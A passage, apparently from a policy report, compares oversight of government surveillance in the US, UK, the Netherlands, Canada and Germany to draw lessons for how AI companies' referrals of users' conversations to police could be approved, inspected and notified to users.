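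How often the court appears to change government requests depends heavily on what is counted. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, of which the court modified 34, or about 2%, and refused none. Walton's staff counted from July to September of that year and found that 24.4% of matters had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Walton acknowledged that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court caused it.

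Since 2015 the law has required the reporting of figures closer to Walton's. They appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which counts an application as refused if the government drops it because the court has indicated that it would refuse it. The Justice Department still counts final applications, and it gave Congress both sets of figures for 2025 (Department of Justice, 2026). By the department's method there were 254 applications, 250 of which involved electronic surveillance. Of those 250, the court modified eight and refused none. By the courts' method there were 257 applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.

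The court approved about 61% of applications without changes in 2025. The figure for the same kinds of application in 2024 was 74%, based on figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, but two years are too few to show a trend. A modification can be anything from a shorter authorisation to a new reporting duty or a change in which phone line the agency may tap, and the surveillance usually still goes ahead. About 7% of the 2025 applications failed completely or lost at least one target, place or method, which is a better measure of how often the court refuses surveillance.

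The change of method also makes comparisons over time unreliable. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had refused a record number of applications in 2017, 26 in full and 50 in part, compared with 21 in all the decades before. At least part of that increase came from counting applications that earlier totals had left out.

### Why the approval rate proves so little

The legal scholar Clarke argued in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) that even a near-perfect approval rate is poor evidence against the court. An application takes government staff time, and a hopeless one embarrasses lawyers who will soon face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, the lawyers also know well what the judges will accept, and in doubtful cases the court tells them beforehand. They therefore have little reason to file an application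 that will fail, however strict the court is.

If Clarke is right, other one-sided proceedings should have similar approval rates, and they do. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests in the year to September 2008 for warrants that let police search first and tell the owner later. Clarke concedes that these judges might be rubber-stamping too, but in that case the fault would lie in hearing only one side, and there would be no reason to single out the secret court. Connecticut's courts approved a lower share, 90%, of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases. That fits his account, because most people who seek such an order have never done it before and cannot predict how the judge will rule.

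A little algebra shows how far the point goes. Let *p* be the share of applications that deserve refusal, *d* the share of those that the approver catches, and *f* the share of sound applications that the approver refuses by mistake. Then

refusal rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The published figures give only the left-hand side. The right-hand side can be very different for two approvers who never refuse a sound application, as a hypothetical example shows.

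| Per 1,000 applications | Careful police, careful approver | Careless police, careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that deserve refusal | 20 | 200 |
| Refused | 20 | 20 |
| Approved although they deserved refusal | 0 | 180 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |

The table also suggests that the two columns result from how police adapt to their approver. Police who face a careful approver learn not to send weak applications, so strictness can lower the refusal rate, while police who face a careless one may stop screening out weak applications. The refusal rate can therefore fall either because strict review has deterred weak applications or because the approver has stopped scrutinising them.

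Comparing approval rates can reveal mistakes when approvers handle similar files. If one judge refuses a fifth of them and a colleague refuses none, they would disagree on about a fifth, so at least one of them is often wrong. The gaps between Utah's judges are therefore better evidence than the 98% figure. Finding out which judge is wrong requires someone to reread the files, as the Utah researchers did with 231 of them, though they could reread only approvals.

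### What the judges were not told

Rereading an application is not enough to catch what the applicant left out. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges of the secret court approved successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russian intelligence. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, including seven in the first.

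The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had been an approved contact of another US intelligence agency and had told it about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. That relationship gave an innocent explanation for conduct that the application presented as suspicious. When an FBI agent asked about the relationship before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The bureau also failed to tell the court that a man who had supplied much of the information in a crucial dossier had contradicted parts of it in an interview. The Justice Department eventually conceded that the last two authorisations were invalid.

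The four judges had help from the court's lawyers and far more time than a judge on call in Utah, but this made no difference because the missing facts were in files that only the agencies could open.

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. FBI agents must keep a file of documents that support each fact in an application, and his auditors asked for the files for 29 applications from eight field offices. Four files were missing, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. By the end of the audit in 2021, his staff had found more than 400 breaches of the procedure in the 29 applications.

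The Justice Department judged that only a handful of the errors were material and that none invalidated an authorisation. That is somewhat reassuring, but the department was assessing its own work. The files also support only the facts that an application states, so an agent can document every sentence and still leave out an important fact.

The warrant for Breonna Taylor's home involved both kinds of failure. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Taylor during a raid in March 2020. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations showed that officers had lied to obtain the warrant. They also cite reports that the judge had signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. A careful reader could have noticed that the application contained little to justify entering without knocking, but careful reading would not have exposed the lie.

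### Adding someone to argue back

James Robertson, a former judge on the secret court, thought it needed to hear both sides to be properly informed, according to the Federal Bar Association (2016). Congress partly addressed this in 2015 by requiring the court to appoint an outside lawyer, or amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds this inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended the requirement to the court's review of Section 702, a programme under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

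These lawyers have had mixed success. In 2015 Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans were unlawful, and the court disagreed. In 2018 outside lawyers objected that the FBI kept no separate record of searches about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, the government appealed and lost, and the FBI had to change its rules. The court might have reached the same result without the lawyers, but it had approved the procedures for years without requiring such records.

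The outside lawyers have almost no effect on routine applications because they rarely see them. In 2024 the government submitted 352 applications, and the court and its appeal court appointed outside lawyers seven times. Clarke had predicted that using them in a few important cases would barely change the approval rate, and for outright refusals this has proved right. The Senate voted in 2020 to give outside lawyers a wider role in sensitive cases, but the change did not become law.

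An advocate in the Page case would have needed access to the FBI's files to be of reliable help. One who read only the application would have been missing the same facts as the judge. A sceptical lawyer might have asked whether Page had ever helped another agency, but could not have been confident of finding the answer without the files.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

British police who want communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said) apply to the Office for Communications Data Authorisations. It opened in 2019, after a European court ruled that police needed independent approval to see such records. A specially trained member of the police force first checks that the request is lawful and practical, and a civil servant at the office then decides. The office handles about 200,000 applications a year. Its officers reject a few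 per cent at most but send many more back for rewriting, so the refusal rate alone understates what they do, as it does for the American court.

British law requires a "double lock" for more intrusive measures, such as intercepting what people say. A minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's conclusions. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide. Commissioners refuse well under 1% of the several thousand warrants they review each year. The order may matter, because a commissioner who refuses is overruling a minister who has already taken responsibility for the decision. Officials also know that both will read the papers, so Clarke's explanation could apply here too. The Investigatory Powers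 Commissioner's inspectors later examine how agencies use their powers.

Review has led to more open conflict in the Netherlands. The TIB, a committee that reviews the use of intelligence powers, started work in May 2018. Two of its three members have experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. A minister approves each request first, but the agencies cannot act until the TIB finds the permission lawful. In its first year it found about one request in twenty unlawful, and that share seems to have fallen since. It objected in particular to the agencies' plans to tap internet cables in bulk, because Dutch law requires such taps to be as targeted as possible.

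The agencies complained that the TIB was reading the law too strictly. A temporary act in force since July 2024 moved some approvals in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes from the TIB to another body, which supervises the operations while they run. The act also lets the agencies appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. The TIB had some power, since bypassing it took an act of parliament, but the episode shows that an approver that often refuses requests may lose some of its authority.

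Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, has a much smaller caseload of roughly ten decisions a year. He reviews broad authorisations that ministers give to the country's signals intelligence agency, along with some decisions about the domestic intelligence service, and decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. He must give written reasons, which his office publishes with the secret parts removed. He has approved most authorisations in full, but in several he approved the main request and refused one of its activities. With so few cases, an approval rate would mean little. The published reasons are far more informative because readers can see what the minister failed to explain.

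### When approvers do refuse

No study compares these bodies directly, and their cases are too different for a fair ranking. But several of their clearest refusals and changes concerned something new, where the approver had no previous approval to copy. In January 2025, for example, the American secret court refused the government's proposed use of a surveillance technique because it did not meet the requirements of the statute, according to the office that oversees US intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2025). The Dutch disputes over cables also concerned something new.

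The power to refuse part of a request also seems to help. The American court refused 15 applications in part in 2025 and only three outright, and Canada's commissioner has used the same option. A judge who can only approve or refuse a whole application will probably approve one that is mostly sound.

Help with reviewing applications probably matters too. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that a former chief judge of the American court said in March that its judges often demand changes. The former judge was defending an institution, but the 82 modifications support the claim. Those judges start from an analysis by a lawyer whose job is to find weaknesses, while Utah's judges review warrants on call, alongside bail decisions and protective orders. Their backgrounds seem to make a difference as well. Judges with law degrees were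 less likely to approve applications than the few without, and former prosecutors were less likely to do so than other judges, which surprised the researchers. They warn against treating these correlations as causal.

An approver of AI companies' referrals would have one advantage over the judges in the Page case, because much of the evidence is a conversation that the company holds in full. Someone who read all of it, including the chatbot's replies, could notice that a proposed report leaves out half the exchange, as the report about the Brazilian farmer apparently did. The approver would still not know facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user had bought a gun.

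The workload looks manageable. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals a quarter amount to two or three a day, which is more than the secret court handles but a small fraction of the roughly 12,000 applications a year in Utah. Time is a bigger obstacle, because the secret court normally takes a week and a company that believes an attack is imminent cannot wait that long. American and British surveillance law both let officials act first in an emergency and seek approval within days. OpenAI's threshold requires an imminent risk, so nearly all its referrals would qualify for such an exception and be reviewed only afterwards. Approval could come first mainly in cases that are already slow, such as the San Francisco one, in which Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to call the police.

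Prior approval applies only to disclosures that someone proposes, so an approver would never have seen the Tumbler Ridge account, which nobody at OpenAI proposed to disclose. Prior approval can reduce wrongful referrals, but it cannot find missed ones, and it might even add to them by making each referral more work.

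## Inspection after the fact: commissioners, inspectors general and review boards

An inspector reviews decisions after they are made and can ask for any file, including those in which staff decided not to disclose user data. This review comes too late to stop a police visit, but an inspector could in principle have found the Tumbler Ridge account during the eight months between the ban and the shooting.

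### How an inspection works

Britain publishes one of the fullest accounts of these inspections. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose judges approve warrants, also inspects about 600 public bodies that use covert powers, from the security service MI5 to local councils. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections in 2024, 157 of them at police forces and other law enforcement agencies.

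Inspectors usually read a selection of files, interview staff and write a report with recommendations, then check at a later visit whether anything has changed. In 2024 they visited every undercover police unit in the UK and made 17 recommendations, all of which the police lead for undercover work accepted.

A case at the housing ministry shows what inspectors do when something has gone wrong. Officials investigating unsafe cladding on blocks of flats had hired contractors, who used intermediaries with a false cover story to get information from 17 people in the property business. In law this amounted to running secret informants, and the ministry had no procedures for that. It reported itself in October 2023. The inspectors interviewed staff but found that the ministry held only a sanitised summary of what the contractors had learned, so they met the contractors and obtained their records.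 The ministry has since limited its intelligence gathering to public sources.

Reading a selection of files works for common faults and much less well for rare ones. If a share *p* of the files contains a fault and the inspector reads *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one file in 200 contains a fault, an inspector who reads 100 files has a 39% chance of finding an example, and needs to read about 600 for a 95% chance. Reading more files doesn't help if the fault is never recorded in them.

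Inspectors depend on the people they inspect to report their own errors. Under the British code on interception, an agency that has made a "relevant error", such as keeping intercepted material for too long, must tell the commissioner within ten working days of establishing that the error occurred.

### More errors, mostly typing mistakes

Britain's three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI5 accounted for 203 of them, including 113 that concerned bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. MI5 had reported 43 such errors in 2023. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) attributes the jump to MI5's new checks on the reasons staff record for examining this data, which found many typing mistakes. If that is right, MI5 got better at noticing errors and may not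 have made more of them.

The commissioner was less reassured by the National Crime Agency, whose interception errors rose from 18 to 47. The agency found some of these by actively looking for errors, but others came from poor training and staff who ignored guidance, and the rate had not begun to fall by the end of the year.

There were 1,730 communications data errors that led to a disclosure, about one for every 200 authorisations. Most involved a wrong digit or letter, which staff usually noticed before it did any harm.

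The commissioner must tell a person about an error that has caused them significant harm if doing so is in the public interest. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, inspectors investigated eleven potentially serious errors in 2023, and two met this test. One concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. In 2024 inspectors investigated nine errors involving communications data, and none met it.

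Four of those nine ended with police officers visiting the wrong people. In three of them, officers were trying to find somebody missing or in distress. In the fourth, officers investigating child grooming questioned the occupants of a home traced from an incomplete internet address. The phone company had warned in a note attached to the data that the address was incomplete. The commissioner decided that none of the people visited had suffered significant harm, so his office did not write to them. People mistakenly questioned about child grooming might well disagree. If an overseer of AI companies adopted the same test, it would probably treat most wrongful referrals as harmless, because they end with officers at the door and no arrest.

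### What MI5 kept to itself

MI5 failed badly in its duty to report errors. The agency has to delete material obtained under a warrant once it no longer needs it, and to limit how many copies staff make. Judges rely partly on assurances that it does so when they approve its warrants. In January 2016 an MI5 compliance team warned that staff might be holding data in "ungoverned spaces", according to a letter quoted by the website about:intel.

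*Applications for approval of warrants by the Home Office* (Fulford, 2019) established that the agency's management board had a clear view of the problem by January 2018 at the latest. Sir Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, quotes an internal paper from October 2018 that described the risk that, if told, he "may be unwilling to authorise further warrants". The paper envisaged briefing him anyway, but its list of actions did not include a briefing.

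Fulford received a vague letter on 21 February 2019. Six days later MI5 officials gave him a briefing with slides, which they collected before he left. He asked for a written account, received it on 11 March, and sent inspectors in a week later. The inspectors confirmed that MI5 lacked proper control over where it kept warranted data and whether it deleted that data. The problem had probably existed since his office began work.

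*Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in a case that two campaign groups brought over the failures, dates the lapse even earlier. MI5 accepted that it should have told the commissioner in 2016. The ten-day limit, which came into force later, would not necessarily have prevented the delay. It runs only from when an agency's internal processes have established an error, so an agency that takes longer to reach that conclusion can also report later.

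Inspectors had been visiting MI5 throughout. They presumably concentrated on warrants and how officers used them, and nothing in a warrant file would have revealed a forgotten copy in a shared folder.

Fulford had more leverage than most inspectors because he also oversaw the judges who approve the warrants. He accepted that MI5 could handle new material lawfully, on condition that his inspectors return frequently, starting on 15 April, and talk to staff directly instead of relying on managers' accounts of internal conversations. If the inspectors could not reassure him, the judges would probably refuse warrants for data held in the system. MI5 undertook to have automatic deletion running for one category of data by the end of April, so the commissioner had obtained in about six weeks what the agency's own compliance staff had failed to get in three years.

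The tribunal called the failure to tell the commissioner "a serious misjudgment", according to a summary by the London barristers Brick Court Chambers, and also criticised successive home secretaries. But it refused to quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete data, Euronews (2023) reported.

### Believing the agency over the file

In 2022, IPCO's inspectors began examining a later MI5 case, the handling of a violent neo-Nazi informant known as Agent X, who had used his role to terrorise his girlfriend. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, they found an official record authorising MI5 to depart from its policy of never confirming or denying who its agents are. Their draft report correctly concluded that an officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an agent, but they later abandoned that conclusion.

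MI5 denied it. Sir Brian Leveson, who had succeeded Fulford, at first stood by the inspectors and pointed out that MI5 had produced no documents to support its version. MI5 repeated the denial, and the final report of March 2024 adopted it, citing the journalist's witness statement as confirmation although the statement contained no such confirmation. The journalist could have settled the question, but the BBC learned of the episode only in 2025.

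That year the High Court remarked that the facts seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5" (BBC, *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*). Leveson's deputy then carried out a full investigation, which found serious and systemic failures and established that MI5 had twice given the inspectors wrong assurances (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). The home secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5 (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026).

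The original inspection partly succeeded. It found serious faults in how MI5 had managed X as an informant, which the inspectors could judge from the files, relying less heavily on MI5's word. IPCO required immediate changes. MI5 rewrote its policies, and inspectors have tested the new ones at later visits.

### Auditing the FBI's searches

The strongest evidence that inspection can change behaviour comes from the FBI. Under Section 702, agencies collect foreigners' communications, which inevitably include messages to and from Americans. FBI staff can search part of the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Until 2024, the search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers check compliance by visiting field offices and reviewing samples of the search logs. The secret court forced the FBI to keep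 written reasons for searches after 2018, and the lawyers could check those reasons.

A 2022 court opinion, which the government published in May 2023, disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. One analyst searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had enough of a connection to foreign influence to justify it. Other staff searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests after the murder of George Floyd.

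The FBI changed its systems in 2021 and 2022. Its software had included Section 702 data in searches by default, and staff now had to choose to include it. They also had to explain each search for an American in their own words and get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the number of search terms about Americans that the FBI used:

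| Year to November | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

More than half of the 2021 total came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, but the fall is steep even without it. The change of default probably caused most of the fall, since it removed searches that staff had never meant to run on this data.

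The share of searches that comply with the rules is a better measure than the number of searches, which may have fallen partly because agents became too nervous to run some that they should have. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of the searches they sampled from before the reforms complied, compared with 96% afterwards. The FBI was auditing itself, but the Justice Department's checks also found that compliance had improved.

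Congress wrote many of these changes into law in 2024. It also required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American, not just a sample as before, and banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes and reports that supporters and critics still disagree about what the figures show.

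The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the widespread improper searching had stopped. The same review reported that FBI staff had been using a filter that could bring up a target's communications with particular Americans. The bureau had not treated this as a search, so nobody logged or audited it until the Justice Department objected. The published search counts were therefore too low by an unknown amount.

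### Phone records and the board that could only advise

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member body that Congress created on the advice of the commission on the September 11 attacks. Its members can read classified files and question officials, but they cannot order an agency to do anything. The board also lacks the backing that the FBI's auditors had from a court that could refuse to renew the whole programme.

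The best-known report of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board came out in January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had been approving the collection since 2006. The board concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme and that it should end. It also examined the 12 counterterrorism cases in which the government claimed the records had helped, and found none in which they had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

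A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress banned bulk collection the following month. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Snowden's leak started the debate and a panel appointed by President Obama had reached much the same conclusion a month before it. The board's particular contribution was probably its check of the 12 cases, which defenders of the programme had relied on and no outsider could examine.

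Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the agency could request those connected to a suspect. The board also examined this system and reported in 2020 that it had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have. The agency had shut the system down the year before, after receiving records it had no right to.

Congress ignored the board at least as readily. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring court approval for FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data. A similar requirement failed in the House of Representatives the following April on a 212 to 212 vote.

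A Canadian inspector with equally weak powers did better because a judge took up its finding. Under warrants, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service collected data about people who were not themselves a threat, such as those who had been in touch with a suspect. From 2006 it kept this data and analysed it at a special centre. The judges who approved the warrants learned of the centre only after almost ten years, from the annual report of the Security Intelligence Review Committee, which inspected the service at the time. In October 2016 Justice Simon Noël of the Federal Court ruled that keeping the data was illegal and that the service had breached its duty to be open with the court. The service immediately stopped its staff from using the data, and in 2019 Parliament passed stricter rules for keeping such collections.

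### Removing the inspectors

In January 2025 the Trump administration told the board's three Democratic members to resign, and dismissed them when they refused. That left one member, Beth Williams, two short of the quorum the board needs to publish a report or open a new investigation. Within days of those dismissals, the administration also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate government departments from inside. In May the FBI closed the audit office that had measured its compliance with search rules at 82% and then 96%.

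Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had defended the secret court's record to the Senate in 2013 as its head, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order that July. In a separate case in June 2026, the Supreme Court decided that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

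The board members' case was apparently still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board. James writes for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Supreme Court's ruling has made the members' position much harder. Their best remaining argument may be that the board only gives advice and so does not exercise the president's powers. If that argument succeeds, the board will keep its independence because it has so little power.

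In Britain, the home secretary sets the budget of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the Home Office. For 2025–26 she allocated it £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020. IPCO warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions for the police.

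### Section 702 after the deadline

Another check in American surveillance law is that Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. This gives members a reason to ask how the FBI has behaved, and it led to the 2024 changes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress postponed the next deadline, 20 April 2026, by ten days and then by another 45. On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, and the law lapsed at midnight the next day, for the first time since 2008. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) blames the collapse of the talks on a row over one of President Trump's appointments.

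The lapse of Section 702 changed little that night because the secret court had already approved the surveillance until March 2027, and the law lets collection continue for as long as that approval lasts, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that wants the law reformed. Companies must still hand over data, though McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that some lawmakers feared a court challenge from a company. Without a new law, the rules for ordinary intelligence surveillance will apply once the approval runs out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. Those rules generally require an individual court order for each target.

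The expiry date puts less pressure on the agencies than it appears to, because the programme can continue for nine months afterwards. Congress was also debating the renewal while the oversight board's dismissed members were still out of office.

### What inspectors need

Access matters most, and inspectors may have to fight for it. During a visit to the British Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO noticed that applications for certain overseas operations referred to assessments it had never seen. The foreign secretary refused to hand them over, saying they were outside IPCO's remit, and offered a summary of his conclusions instead. No public body had refused the commissioner a document before. Without his legal power to compel disclosure, Leveson would have had only the summary. He used that power to send the next foreign secretary a formal demand, and had the documents by September 2024.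 A general election in between may have helped.

A duty to report errors works when the body that made them then looks for more. When MI5 found that it had left a covert camera accessible after the camera's authorisation had ended, it checked its other cameras and reported ten more cases. The 2016 data failures show the limits of the duty, because the paper of October 2018 correctly identified the likely penalty for reporting them. An overseer can reduce the incentive to hide errors by treating concealment much more harshly than the original mistake.

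Inspectors who can only make recommendations often wait a long time for changes. IPCO has complained for years about the ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted communications. The Home Office planned to replace it in 2020, postponed the replacement to 2025–26, and in July 2024 told police forces to develop their own. The commissioner called the lack of a proper plan "unacceptable". His judges could in theory have refused police warrants until the Home Office produced one, but that would have halted criminal investigations, so the power is useful only for grave failures. The Dutch temporary act of 2024 provides a more proportionate power by letting the body that supervises certain operations order the agencies to stop one or destroy the data.

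Even a firm finding may have little lasting effect if the government can change the rule it was based on. In 2023 IPCO's inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements with companies to hand over communications data voluntarily. Under a code of practice, agencies were not supposed to invite such disclosures by relying on exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, argued that they needed no exemption because the law already allowed such sharing, so customers could expect it. Leveson thought it "wholly unrealistic" to suppose that customers knew such complex legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made an error. But he also accepted that the rule was unworkable if applied strictly, because so many businesses now count as telecommunications operators. The government dropped the rule from the new code in June 2025. The inspection exposed a little-known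 way for companies to pass data to the state, but the agencies did not have to stop using it.

The commissioner has little power over the companies. Telecommunications operators made 360 of the 1,730 communications data errors in 2024, and the commissioner cannot formally classify any of those 360 as serious, whatever harm it did. Early that year, a fault at one operator caused anomalies in records it had disclosed to every police force in the country. IPCO could only satisfy itself that nobody had suffered harm, approve a safer way of making requests and leave the Home Office to deal with the operator. An inspector with these powers could examine what the police did with a referral from OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI should have made it.

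An inspector would also need to examine closed cases, the flagged conversations that a reviewer read and did not refer. OpenAI makes so few referrals that one inspector could read them all. Closed cases are presumably far more numerous, and missed referrals among them are likely to be rare. If one closed case in 1,000 were a missed referral, an inspector would have to read about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Starting with accounts that the company had banned for violence would shorten the search considerably, but only if the company had kept the conversations and the reviewer's reasons. OpenAI has not said whether it keeps these records.

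## Notice to users, complaints and appeals

A user who complains identifies the file to review, while an inspector has to search for mistakes. The user may also know things that the file doesn't contain, for example that a rifle mentioned in it never existed. But users can complain only if they learn of the disclosure.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance by public bodies, shows how much notice matters. It opened in 2000 but upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until claimants could rely on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, The Register (2016) reported. The tribunal later ruled that some practices dating from long before the leak were unlawful, but claimants had not known to complain about them.

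### Who has to tell the user

US federal law does not generally require officers to notify a user when they obtain conversations with a warrant or account details with a subpoena. Officers serve the warrant or subpoena on the company, which may tell the user unless a gag order forbids it. Under 18 USC 2705, a judge must grant such an order if there is reason to believe notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The statute sets no maximum length for the order.

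Gag orders are common. When Microsoft sued the government over them in 2016, it disclosed that 2,576 of the federal demands it had received in 18 months came with gag orders, 1,752 of them with no end date. It dropped the case in 2017, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year. The FBI can impose a gag itself when it issues a national security letter, which demands basic account information without a judge's approval. The company can then ask a court to review the gag.

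California gives users more protection. Since 2016, police there have had to notify the target of a warrant for electronic data when they carry out the warrant. If they obtain data in an emergency, they have three court days to send the target a written statement of the facts that gave rise to the emergency. A judge can postpone the notice for up to 90 days at a time. The San Francisco police, whom Anthropic called in August, are subject to this law, but it is unclear whether the notice rule covers information that a company volunteers.

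OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about government demands for their data, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. If OpenAI cannot tell users at the time, it promises to do so later, for instance once a gag order expires. Anthropic's published policy does not promise this, although the company wrote in its report on requests in late 2025 that "users have a right to know when their data is requested". If a government agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally asks the agency to approach the customer first.

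These promises apply only when a government asks for data. Neither company promises to tell a user about a referral, at the time or later, and the law does not appear to prevent them from doing so. A gag order under section 2705 forbids a company to reveal a warrant, subpoena or court order, and a referral involves none of these. If the police later get a warrant, a gag order can stop the company from revealing it, but as the statute is worded, the order does not cover the earlier referral. The Florida woman and the Namyangju man found out because officers came to their homes. If the police had decided that the messages were harmless and stayed away, they would probably never have known.

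### Notice after a delay

In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on German wiretapping, said that people have little chance of challenging secret surveillance in court unless the state tells them about it afterwards. The court did not require notice in every case, because notice can ruin a long investigation. In a 2016 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that authorities must notify the people affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation.

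German criminal procedure, for example, requires the authorities to notify people affected by covert measures once notice would no longer endanger the investigation, anyone's life or certain other interests. If they haven't done so within twelve months of the measure ending, they need a court's permission to wait longer, and the court sets the new period. The court can excuse them permanently only if it is almost certain that notice will never become possible.

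Court oversight matters because officials often fail to notify people when nobody checks. Hans-Jörg Albrecht and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg studied German wiretapping files for a report published in 2003, and in most cases found no sign that anyone had notified the people affected. Germany tightened its notice rules in 2008.

A European who suspects that OpenAI, for example, has sent their conversations to the FBI can also ask the company. The GDPR gives people a right to know who has received their data, and the Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a company must normally name the recipients if asked. National laws can restrict this right to protect criminal investigations, and few people would think to ask. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report some suspected crimes but does not require them to tell the user.

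### Complaining on a hunch

British law has no general rule that people must be told afterwards that they were under surveillance. Instead, anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal free of charge, a safeguard the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2010. Singh (2025) says in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave after seven years as the tribunal's president, that complainants do not necessarily have to produce evidence and can often just describe what they believe happened.

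The public body must then give the tribunal whatever documents it requires. If the judges doubt its answer, they can send in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors, without warning if necessary. In one case a police force claimed to hold nothing relevant, so inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and reviewed the records. When the judges hear secret evidence without the complainant, they can appoint a lawyer, known as counsel to the tribunal, to cross-examine witnesses and argue for releasing as much as possible.

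The tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001, about 250 in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023. It received more than 800 in 2024, but over 400 of those arose from the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. About a third of complaints are about the intelligence agencies, and the rest are about the police, councils and other public bodies.

Few complaints succeed. In 2009 the tribunal completed 125 cases and upheld one, only the fourth success since it opened. Singh gave no recent percentage but called the number of successes relatively small, and said that the tribunal dismisses the vast majority of cases as "frivolous or vexatious". A body that accepts complaints based on a hunch will receive many unfounded ones, so the low success rate does not prove that the tribunal favours the agencies.

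The bigger weakness is that unsuccessful complainants learn so little. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*, "no determination" can mean either that nobody did anything to the complainant that the tribunal can examine, or that a public body did something lawful, but the tribunal doesn't tell the complainant which.

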